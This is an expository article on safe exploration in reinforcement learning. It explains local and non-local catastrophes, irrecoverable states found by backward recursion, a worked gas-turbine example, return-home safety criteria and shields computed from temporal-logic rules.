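# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and the difference between local and non-local catastrophes

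## Learning by trial and what counts as a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to play games, steer robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. Learning this way is a problem where some errors are intolerable. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can try actions it does not yet understand without causing a catastrophe. Local and non-local catastrophes differ in when they become unavoidable. The agent can avert a local catastrophe with the last action before it would happen. A non-local catastrophe becomes unavoidable after an earlier error, so a safeguard that checks only the next action comes too late.

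### How an agent finds out that an action is dangerous

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's state is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as where it stands, where the dirt is and whether the mop is wet. Its actions are what it can do. It earns reward for clean floors, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where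 the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

If the robot only repeated the best action it had found so far, it would never discover a better way to mop. It therefore has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In epsilon-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent takes its best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot, standing at an electrical outlet, has ten actions to choose from, one of which is to push the wet mop into the outlet. Each visit then carries at least a 1 percent chance of that action, and after a hundred visits the robot has more likely than not done it. Another method, R-max, gives unexplored actions an optimistic value, which would draw the robot towards the outlet. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither method includes any means of avoiding danger, and that more sophisticated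 strategies that follow one exploratory plan for a long time could do more harm than isolated random moves.

A model-free agent, which has no description of how its environment works, estimates how good each action is and corrects the estimate using the rewards it receives. It gets no reward from an action it has never taken, so it cannot correct that estimate directly, although a neural network may generalise from similar actions. Without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or one like it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls this the fundamental problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) makes the same point about states. An agent that explores at random must visit an undesirable state before that state can be labelled undesirable, and the survey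 concludes that nobody can keep an agent entirely out of such states without outside knowledge. One bad experience is usually not enough either. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders gives the example of a self-driving car that receives a penalty, or negative reward, for running someone over, and says it would have to do so many times before it learned to stop.

The argument applies only to agents without prior knowledge. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Saunders and colleagues similarly observe that chemists avoid certain substances to which no human has ever been exposed. An agent with a good enough model of its environment could in principle avoid dangers it has never encountered, but it would have to build that model by exploring safe regions or get it from somebody.

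Engineers often supply the knowledge by hand. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed routine that overrides its learned policy near the ground and makes the helicopter climb. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubt it will work for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, which can fail in too many ways to list. They count safe exploration among the problems where the designer has given the agent the right objective and the agent causes harm through ignorance. Their stated goal is that exploratory actions should not lead to harm that outweighs the long-term value of exploring, which would permit a disaster if the lesson were valuable enough.

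Simulation and demonstration are two other sources of knowledge that could reduce the need for dangerous trial and error. In a simulator, the robot can short-circuit outlets without causing real damage. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a set of test environments, describes training mostly or entirely in simulation as typical practice. It predicts a shift towards training in the real world because simulators struggle with complexities such as control shared by humans and machines. Saunders and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can accurately simulate how people change their behaviour in response to a machine, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The post *Online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes* adds that failures in a simulation are acceptable only as long as the agent cannot get out of it.

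Demonstrations by a competent human give the agent a much safer starting policy than random behaviour. But any deviation from the human's policy can produce an unsafe action, and further reinforcement learning can reintroduce catastrophic behaviour. García and Fernández ask what the agent should do in a state for which no demonstration exists. An agent that explores in order to surpass its teacher will eventually reach such states. Demonstrations reduce the number of dangerous trials, possibly by a great deal, but do not guarantee that there will be none.

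### Four definitions of catastrophe

Whether zero is the right target depends on what counts as a catastrophe, which the literature defines in several ways. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, an overseer might tolerate a learning car driving too slowly but not hitting a pedestrian. This definition requires no formal specification, since people can often recognise a dangerous action that they could not have described beforehand. But it applies to single actions, judged as the agent proposes them, so it covers only the harm that an overseer can foresee from that action.

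Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his more precise version, an agent works in episodes, each of which produces a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. An oracle, such as a human quality tester, judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. It should say yes only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible enough that we could expect the agent to handle them. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so the agent can learn about catastrophes before it acts in the real world. The agent has no time to consult the oracle during real episodes, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

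This model removes the need for real trials, but it has limitations. With unlimited questions to the oracle, the designer could search every possible environment for one in which the agent fails, and train on each failure, but the search grows exponentially. Christiano also has to assume that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objected that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle looks only at what the agent observes, some conceivable environment will produce the catastrophic observation regardless of the agent's behaviour. Fixing this requires either limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle judge the agent's decisions. Judging decisions fits Christiano's own condition about bad decisions, and because the oracle sees the whole transcript, the bad decision it identifies may come long before the crash.

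Engineers of industrial plants have wanted a definition of catastrophe that a computer can check. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, define a transition as fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ. Their test case is a simplified gas turbine with two state variables, fuel f and a damaging vibration, or "humming", h. The reward for arriving in a state is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and τ is −1. The definition is exact and needs no overseer, but it combines output and damage in one number, so high output can offset damage. At half fuel (f = 0.5), a humming of 8 gives a reward of about −1.5, which is fatal. At f = 0.9, the same humming gives about +0.8, which is not fatal, even though every action available from that state makes the next transition fatal.

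A list of forbidden states, which the designer specifies and the agent must avoid, prevents this mixing. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this approach as well suited to robots in hazardous places such as disaster sites. But someone must be able to draw up the list, and the objection to hand-coded safeguards applies here too. The list covers only the dangers its author foresaw, whereas an overseer can still object to something nobody had thought of.

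### Why a limit on expected cost is a different requirement

All four definitions can support a flat prohibition, but much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses something weaker, the constrained MDP. The designer adds a cost function c alongside the reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a threshold ξ. Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular formulations and attribute its popularity to its mathematics. Cost accumulates in the same way as reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into a single sum with a weight on the cost, in effect treating each failure as a deduction from the reward.

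A limit on average cost allows failures as long as they are rare or minor enough. If the cost is 1 when a car hits someone and 0 otherwise, and ξ is 0.01, a policy that hits someone on one trip in a hundred satisfies the constraint. Real experiments are often far more permissive. In a test on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assigned a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and set the threshold at 20. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms on bumps and near misses, but it would be inappropriate for collisions with pedestrians.

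The gap between the two requirements narrows as the threshold falls. The probability of entering a forbidden state at least once in an episode is never greater than the expected number of visits, so a limit of 0.001 expected visits also keeps the chance of any visit to 0.001 or less. But if that chance is 0.001 in each of a thousand independent episodes, the chance of at least one visit is about 63 percent. The constraint amounts to a prohibition only at ξ = 0, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. Even then, it applies only to the policy that solves the problem, and the agent may run many worse ones while learning. García and Fernández also criticize constrained criteria in general because a suitable threshold is hard to choose and the constraint does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Wachi and colleagues list stricter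 formulations, which require the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1. Researchers use these when safety must also hold during learning.

### Local and non-local catastrophes

Designing a safeguard requires deciding when it should act, as well as what counts as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues faced this problem in their experiments on Atari games, in which a human blocked the agent's dangerous actions. Dying in a video game does no real harm, so they had to stipulate which events would count as catastrophes. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game in which each player moves a paddle up and down, they declared the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. They called entering it a "locally avoidable" catastrophe, because the paddle can turn back just before it enters. Losing a point, by contrast, often can't be prevented just before the ball passes the paddle, because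 the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. They called such catastrophes "non-local" and observed that preventing them takes much more understanding of the environment.

Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so the overseer needed no skill at the game and only had to see that the zone was close and press "up". To prevent lost points, the overseer would have had to play Pong well and notice the agent's mistake as it happened. They add in a footnote that driving involves both local and non-local catastrophes, and that they expect their method to be more useful for the local ones. Their paper covers the distinction in one paragraph, and the three-page version, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), also titled *Trial without Error*, omits it.

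In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides on the same work, Evans treats locality as a matter of degree that depends on how far away the point of no return is. One of his examples is a truck speeding on a slippery road. Some arithmetic shows how much the surface matters. A vehicle travelling at 65 miles an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, needs about 60 metres and four seconds to stop. If its controller makes ten decisions a second, the last forty or so come too late, unless the vehicle can swerve. On a surface that allows only 2 metres per second squared, stopping takes more than fourteen seconds. Christiano's speeding car is therefore a non-local catastrophe on most roads, and a safeguard cannot determine how early to intervene without information about the friction.

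The overseer's reaction time also matters. Saunders remarks in *Q&A with William Saunders* that a safety driver may find it hard to notice trouble and take over in time, so a human may be unable to prevent a catastrophe that the agent's last action could avert. Evans suggests wide safety margins, with the overseer blocking actions well before they become dangerous. This is easy for the forbidden zone in Pong, because the overseer can draw the line higher up the screen, though this also blocks some harmless moves. It is much less clear where to draw a line that protects against losing points.

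Locality is different from severity, though the two are easy to confuse. A robot that pushes a wet mop into an outlet causes a serious catastrophe, but a local one, because it can avoid the harm by not pushing. Losing a point in Pong is trivial and usually non-local. Locality also differs from irreversibility, which concerns what can happen after the event. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define catastrophe as irreparable error. A crashed helicopter that cannot take off again would meet that definition, regardless of how late the pilot could have prevented the crash.

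| Outcome | Harm | Way back afterwards? | Can the last action avert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle enters the forbidden zone in Pong | None in the ordinary game | Yes | Yes |
| Lost point in Pong | One point | Yes, play resumes | Often not |
| Wet mop in an electrical outlet | Serious | Probably not | Yes |
| Speeding truck leaves a slippery road | Serious | No | Usually not |

The truck is still on the road and undamaged, but no policy can guarantee that it will get back to safety. Hans and colleagues called such a state "supercritical".

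## How theory defines the point where a catastrophe becomes unavoidable

Hans and colleagues, who worked on industrial plant control at Siemens, defined a fatal transition as one whose reward falls below the threshold τ. An action is fatal in a given state if it could cause a fatal transition. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that the agent avoids fatal transitions. A state is critical if such a policy exists but at least one action is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe, so no single action there can cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.

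A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and returns the agent from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of non-fatal steps. Safe exploration is possible only if such a policy exists and the agent starts in a safe state.

Later papers usually say "irrecoverable" where Hans and colleagues said "supercritical". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Control theorists usually describe the same boundary using the viability kernel, the set of all states from which a system can avoid failure forever.

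### Working backwards from the catastrophe

One can find the irrecoverable states by starting at the catastrophe and working backwards. Let C be the set of catastrophe states and set U₀ = C. Each pass then enlarges the set by the rule

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {s : every action in s has a chance greater than 0 of leading into Uₖ}.

The first pass starts with the catastrophic states and adds the states in which every available action may immediately cause the catastrophe. Each later pass adds the states in which every action may lead to a state already in the set, and the procedure stops when a pass adds nothing. Every state in the final set, U, that is not itself a catastrophe is irrecoverable. If the environment has finitely many states, the procedure must eventually stop, because every pass except the last adds at least one state.

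This makes exact the distinction between local and non-local catastrophes, which Saunders and colleagues drew only in words. A catastrophe is local if the first pass adds nothing, because every state outside C then has at least one action certain to avoid C. Otherwise it is non-local, and the number of passes measures how many steps ahead of the catastrophe an agent can lose any guarantee of avoiding it. If a state joins the set on the fifth pass, some policy can guarantee four more steps without a catastrophe, but no policy can guarantee five. Neither Saunders and colleagues nor Hans and colleagues state the distinction in this form. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, come close when they call a state "k-irrecoverable" if the system will enter the unsafe set within k steps whatever the controller does.

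For the forbidden zone in Pong, the first pass adds nothing as long as the paddle can always turn back. For the car that needs four seconds to stop, about forty decisions come too late, which correspond to about forty passes. If the controller decided only once a second, there would be four or five passes. Because the number of passes depends on how often the controller decides, comparing environments requires multiplying that number by the time between decisions.

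Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, run the same recursion on the complement. They start with all states that are not violations and repeatedly discard those where no action keeps the agent inside the current set with probability 1, which are the states that the rule above adds. They prove that the remaining set shrinks to the viability kernel even when there are infinitely many states, provided that the initial safe set is closed, the action set is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with state and action.

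The rule counts any chance above zero, so it is very strict in a world with randomness. Suppose a Pong opponent always has some tiny probability of playing a ball that nobody could return. Then no policy can guarantee never to lose a point, and the recursion adds every state to U. This result is correct but useless, so researchers relax the requirement. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a policy that avoids failure with probability 1 − δ over a chosen number of steps T. The designer must then choose δ and T, which again raises the previous section's question of how much risk to tolerate.

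### A turbine that is lost while its reward is high

The simplified gas turbine of Hans and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. At each step, the agent can lower the fuel f by 0.05, leave it, or raise it by 0.05. The new humming is the old humming multiplied by twice the new fuel level, with a minimum of one fifth of that level. Humming therefore fades below half fuel and grows above it, faster the higher the fuel. The reward, 4f² minus a term for the humming, favours high fuel.

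Suppose the turbine is at fuel 0.95 with humming 1.0, and the agent cuts fuel as fast as the rules allow. The table compares this with the same cuts starting at humming 0.19, the lowest value possible at that fuel level.

| Fuel after the cut | Humming, from 1.0 | Reward | Humming, from 0.19 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.14 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| 0.85 | 3.06 | 2.56 | 0.58 | 2.88 |
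| 0.80 | 4.90 | 1.66 | 0.93 | 2.54 |
| 0.75 | 7.34 | 0.18 | 1.40 | 2.19 |
| 0.70 | 10.28 | −2.15 (fatal) | 1.95 | 1.83 |

If the humming starts at 1.0, the turbine is destroyed on the fifth step, and no other sequence of actions can prevent this. Any sequence that leaves more fuel after the fifth step produces humming of at least 11.0, but the turbine tolerates only about 10.9 even at a fuel level of 0.95, the highest the agent can reach from here. The starting state is therefore irrecoverable and joins the set on the fifth pass. If the humming starts at 0.19, the same fuel cuts save the turbine, with the humming peaking near 3.35 at around half fuel and then fading.

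The rewards after the first cut are 3.14 and 3.24, so a safeguard based only on reward could barely distinguish a doomed turbine from a healthy one. Hans and colleagues say the particular difficulty of their test is that many states that look safe by their current reward are supercritical.

The equations also show that, at fuel 0.95, the agent can save the turbine as long as the humming is below about 0.41. Just above that value, the ninth cut is fatal, so a catastrophe can become unavoidable at least nine steps before it happens. An agent that starts at the same fuel level with humming 0.19 is in a safe state. If it leaves the fuel unchanged for one step, the humming rises to 0.36 and the state is critical. After a second unchanged step, the humming reaches 0.69 and the turbine can no longer be saved, although the reward for that step is 3.60, close to the maximum. Even if the agent then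 cuts the fuel as fast as possible, the fatal step comes six steps later.

### Exploring the turbine with a fallback policy

Hans and colleagues wanted an agent to explore the turbine without knowing these equations or taking a single fatal step. They used a fallback policy, which takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state and leads it back to states it knows. Existing plants often have a basic controller that can do this. For the turbine, the researchers wrote a rule that raises the fuel when it is at or below 0.4 and cuts it otherwise. In a second experiment, the agent learned its fallback policy from 324 recorded steps taken by a teacher.

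Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn a fallback policy. It maximises the sum of rewards, and a high sum can include a fatal step. Hans and colleagues replaced the sum with the worst single reward still to come:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ runs over the states that may follow action a, and R is the reward for that step. Q(s, a) is the lowest reward that the agent will ever receive after taking a, if it acts as well as possible and has the worst possible luck. A state is supercritical when even its best action has a Q below τ. The equation thus contains the backward recursion and also gives the distance between the worst reward and the threshold. Any constant below every possible reward also satisfies the equation but is useless, so the researchers specify that they want a non-trivial solution.

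Before each exploratory action, the agent estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took the action and then switched to the fallback policy. It does this by fitting a quadratic function of fuel and humming to the lowest rewards recorded so far. The estimated danger depends on the fallback policy, so the agent will treat an action as unsafe if surviving it would require a better policy.

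The agent also explores gradually, in levels. The starting state has level 0, and each new state the agent finds by exploring has a level one higher than the state it came from. States it discovers while the fallback policy is in control keep the current level. The agent tries every action it considers safe at one level before it moves to the next, and plans a route back to any state with untried actions.

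Neither experiment produced a fatal step, and in both the agent covered a large part of the area it could safely explore. The teacher's record was short, so the learned fallback policy was less safe than it could have been. The agent therefore judged actions unsafe earlier than necessary and explored a smaller area. Even so, policies trained on the data from the second experiment earned an average reward of 1.132 or 1.166 per step, depending on the learning method, compared with 1.166 for the best possible policy.

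These are good results on an easy problem, with two state variables and no randomness. The agent's safety depended on an estimate that extrapolates to untried actions, and Hans and colleagues had no bound on the estimate's error. Their open questions include this missing bound, random environments, and environments with many variables. They had not yet applied the method to a real plant.

### What a safeguard has to know

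If a designer has the complete set U for the turbine, a safeguard needs to check only one step ahead. Before each action, it checks whether the action may lead into U and, if so, substitutes one that does not. A state outside U always has such an action, because the next pass would have added any state without one to U. If the designer defines the whole of U as the catastrophe, the catastrophe becomes local by the definition above.

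A safeguard can therefore prevent a local catastrophe only if it can recognise the catastrophe and knows the immediate result of each action. Preventing a non-local catastrophe requires knowing where the boundary of U lies, which depends on how the environment behaves over many steps. Thomas and colleagues let the engineer specify unsafe states but not irrecoverable ones, because specifying the latter "would require knowledge of the system dynamics". *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a list of forbidden states is not enough, because the agent can reach a state from which it can no longer avoid the forbidden ones.

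Guessing a safety margin does not solve the problem either. If the designer forbids humming above 3, an agent at fuel 0.95 and humming 1.0 will exceed that limit within two steps whatever it does. Exceeding the limit is therefore another non-local catastrophe, with its own irrecoverable states.

However, the designer does not need to know all of U, only one region without catastrophes in which every state has an action that is certain to keep the agent inside. In the turbine, all states with fuel at or below 0.5 and humming at or below 5 form such a region, because humming cannot rise above 5 there if the agent leaves the fuel alone. Somebody who knew only this could run the turbine safely forever, but would earn a reward of at most 1.0 per step instead of 1.166. Tan and colleagues use a control barrier function to mark out such a region, and note that it replaces reasoning over long horizons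 with a one-step check. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, an early workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel suggest that experienced pilots could define a region directly by specifying the positions, speeds and angles from which a robot helicopter would land safely if its controls were shut off.

Computing the boundary is harder. The classical method, according to *VBOC* (2023), repeats the recursion on a grid covering the state space. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a simulated robot described by two coordinates and a heading, Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, used a grid of 101 by 281 by 181, or about five million points. Two more variables with a hundred values each would raise that to about fifty billion. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety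 Certificate Functions*, recommend such numerical methods only for systems with few variables and explicit equations of motion. For larger systems they recommend learned approximations, which lose the exactness of the recursion. Shields, covered in the next section, apply the exact approach to environments small enough to allow it.

An agent can also simulate the future before it acts, instead of storing a boundary. This works if there is an upper limit on how long an irrecoverable state can take to end in catastrophe. Thomas and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both assume there is. For a car approaching an obstacle, the limit is the time it takes to stop. An agent that simulates at least that many steps with a perfect model can recognise every irrecoverable state in time. With an imperfect model, errors accumulate as the simulation gets longer, so the catastrophes that become unavoidable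 longest before they happen are the hardest to foresee.

### Too late to avert and too late to notice

The irrecoverable set depends on the environment and the actions available in it, not on who is watching. A safety driver who notices the danger too late may fail to prevent an avoidable crash. To an observer, this can look the same as a crash that nobody could have averted, but the two need different remedies.

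Saunders and colleagues state that a human can protect an agent only if the environment runs slowly enough for the human to intervene, which rules out tasks that are fast by nature. In their experiments, they slowed the Atari games down while the human was watching. This gave the overseer more time per frame but removed no states from U, because a point that the agent could no longer save at full speed could not be saved in slow motion either. Slowing the game helps with a local catastrophe that happens quickly, but it helps with a non-local one only if the overseer already knows what an early mistake looks like.

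The two problems also differ mathematically. A state belongs to U if every action may lead further into U, since the test is whether even the best action could help. While the overseer is reacting, however, the agent keeps choosing its own actions, and any of them may be wrong. An overseer with a delay of one step must therefore intervene as soon as some action may lead into U. Each additional step of delay expands the set of states that require intervention in the same way.

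Borquez applies the one-step version to automatic safety systems. Engineers often compute the boundary as if a controller could react at any instant, and let the safety system wait until the robot reaches it. But a real controller updates at intervals, and the robot can cross into the irrecoverable set between updates. Borquez expands the boundary to include every state from which the robot could reach that set within one interval. In a simulation with updates every 0.2 seconds, the robot hit an obstacle when the safety system waited for the original boundary, but not when it used the expanded one. The one-step check described above, which examines the result of a proposed action before the agent takes it, already includes this precaution if the designer computed U for the same interval.

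### Keeping a way home

So far, someone has had to know which outcomes are catastrophic and how the environment behaves. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, ask what safety could mean for an agent that is still uncertain about the environment. Their answer starts from the fact that most exploration algorithms assume, with little discussion, that the MDP is ergodic. This means that the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy or, as they put it informally, that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. The efficiency guarantees of algorithms such as R-max hold only in ergodic environments, so they do not cover a helicopter, which cannot fly back to where it started after a crash.

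Moldovan and Abbeel propose that the agent should restrict itself to policies that preserve a way home. It has a belief β, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities P. It follows an outbound policy πₒ from a home state s₀, and at a random time T somebody recalls it. It then switches to a return policy πᵣ. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

there is a πᵣ such that the probability of reaching s₀ from the state at time T, averaged over β, is at least δ.

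A higher δ is therefore safer. At δ = 0.98, the agent must have at least a 98 percent chance of getting home when it is recalled. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require δ = 1, because in most environments there is always a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the machine.

This criterion needs no list of catastrophes, but it identifies a different set of states than the recursion does. A skier in a valley without a lift is unharmed and may remain so, but cannot get back. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) makes the same point about a robot that can avoid failure forever but cannot return because obstacles block its path. Conversely, a car that hits a pedestrian and drives home undamaged satisfies the criterion, unless the state description includes the injury. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a specified safe set, which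 would cover such cases if someone supplied the set.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel defend their definition with three small counterexamples to more obvious ones.

States and actions can't simply be labeled safe or unsafe, because safety depends on how often the agent goes on to take risks. For example, two policies can take the same action in the starting state and pass through the same next state, yet one keeps a way back with probability 0.8 while the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. Or suppose an action breaks a robot one time in ten. The robot stays intact with probability 0.81 under a policy that uses the action twice and 0.73 under a policy that uses it three times, so only the first policy meets a safety level of 0.8.

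This conflicts with the recursion, which sorts states into recoverable and irrecoverable ones, only when the designer tolerates some risk. If the transition probabilities are known and no risk is acceptable, the robot must not use the action even once, and a safeguard needs only a set of states. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the safeguard must also track how much of that tolerance the policy has already used.

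A weaker definition would require only that a way back exist in each environment the agent considers possible. In the second counterexample, the agent considers two environments equally likely. In one, the way back leads through state U (a label in the paper's diagram, not the set above), and in the other through state L. A way back exists in both, but the agent does not know which one to take. This is why the definition requires a single return policy that works across the whole belief.

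The remaining shortcut is to average the possible environments and plan as if the average were real. For example, a door might be either always open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged environment, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that plans with the average expects to get through if it keeps trying. In reality, the agent has a 50 percent chance of being trapped. Moldovan and Abbeel's third example has this structure. They make the same criticism of Hans and colleagues, whose method judges safety by the best estimate of the environment and ignores its uncertainty.

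### The cost of a guarantee, and a cheaper one

The correct definition is computationally hard to apply. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They show this with 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula. They build an environment in which the agent can leave a state only if the variable attached to it is true, and the agent does not know the values. The route home runs through the whole formula and has some chance of being open exactly when the formula has a solution. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the agent might get home could therefore also quickly solve 3SAT.

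The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the environment. The workshop paper reports that a linear program, a standard and efficient kind of optimisation, solves the problem when the transition probabilities are known. The problem is hard when one unknown fact can affect many states at once. Moldovan and Abbeel still consider such correlations necessary, because they let the agent learn about a state before visiting it.

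Their way out is to replace the exact probability of getting home with a lower bound that is easy to compute. The agent plans with the average environment after all, but subtracts a correction for its uncertainty about each action:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s, a, s′) − p(s, a, s′)) ],

where p is the average of P under the belief. The correction is zero when the agent knows exactly what an action does, and becomes more negative as the possible environments disagree. (The conference version prints "max" in the theorem, but its algorithm and the full version have "min", which is what a lower bound requires.) Since the bound never exceeds the true probability, any policy that satisfies it at level δ is δ-safe. The agent first finds the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that meets the bound. The price is that it rejects some policies that are in fact safe.

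A grid world shows how much the algorithm can overestimate risk. Each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. In one layout, a move to the east leaves a way home for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so its true safety is 0.8. The algorithm estimates the chance of failure at 0.4, twice the true value, so it makes the move only if δ, the required probability of safety, is 0.6 or lower. In another layout, it refuses a move at first, then makes it after seeing more of the map and discovering a way back.

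In randomly generated grids, the cautious agent explored more of the map than three ordinary exploration methods, because agents using those methods soon fell into pits they could not climb out of. Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using height data from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and each run lasted 15,000 steps. They measured success by how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map fell.

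| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety constraint got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned using the average environment, without a correction, did as badly even with δ set to 0.98, which supports the third counterexample. Full safety (δ = 1) was not possible on this terrain.

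Caution helped the agent explore in these tests because a trapped agent learns nothing more. An agent that could cause a catastrophe and carry on exploring would not gain this advantage from avoiding it. The safety level applies to each plan separately, because the algorithm as written makes a new plan after every step and treats the agent's current state as the new home. A level of 0.98 therefore does not limit the risk over all 15,000 steps to 2 percent.

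The rover also relied on a map accurate to about a quarter of a metre and on height measurements taken from a distance, so it could judge a slope before driving onto it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later obtained similar guarantees with less computation for a rover that has no map in advance. Its algorithm uses a statistical model to infer the safety of unvisited places from measurements nearby. With high probability, it explores everything it can safely reach without violating the safety constraint. That guarantee requires neighbouring places to resemble each other, so that measurements near a cliff reveal the danger before the rover reaches it.

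## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A shield is a component that checks each action against the irrecoverable set U, and removes or replaces any action that fails the check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute one from a safety rule and a rough description of the environment. The agent then learns as usual, using the actions that remain.

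### From a safety rule to a shield

The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as G, meaning "at every step from now on", and X, meaning "at the next step". For example, G(level < 100) means the level in a tank always stays below 100. The method accepts only rules whose violations can be detected after a finite number of steps. It accepts "the tank never overflows" but not "the tank is eventually full", because a tank that is not yet full might still fill up. Rules can also restrict sequences of actions, as in "a valve that opens stays open for three seconds". A list of forbidden states cannot express this unless the state records when the valve last moved.

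The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. It specifies what may happen after each action, without probabilities, and can leave out details that do not affect the rule. It must allow every outcome that is possible in the real environment, though it may also allow some that are not.

The algorithm uses the rule and the abstraction to build a game between the agent's side and the environment. On each turn, the environment produces any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent's side responds with an action. The agent's side wins if the rule is never broken. The winning region W contains every state from which the agent's side can win whatever the environment does. The backward recursion described earlier can find W, with an opponent's choice in place of chance, so the states outside W are the catastrophic and irrecoverable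 ones. The shield permits an action only if every result that the abstraction allows lies in W.

### A valve that must hold its position

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The agent opens and closes the valve and tries to use as little heating energy as possible, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch. In temporal logic, the rule is

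G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) ∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open).

The third part means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. The fourth is the same for opening.

The algorithm's shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93. The table shows why, assuming the fastest inflow and no outflow.

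| Level when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 (overflow) |

Opening the valve at 94 litres is the decisive error, although the tank still has room for six litres. A safeguard that checked only one second ahead would allow it, since the level cannot exceed 96 by then. At 98 litres, with one second of the holding time left, the agent must either risk an overflow or close the valve too early, and both break the rule. The first pass of the backward recursion therefore adds this state to U, and the second adds the state at 96 litres with two seconds left.

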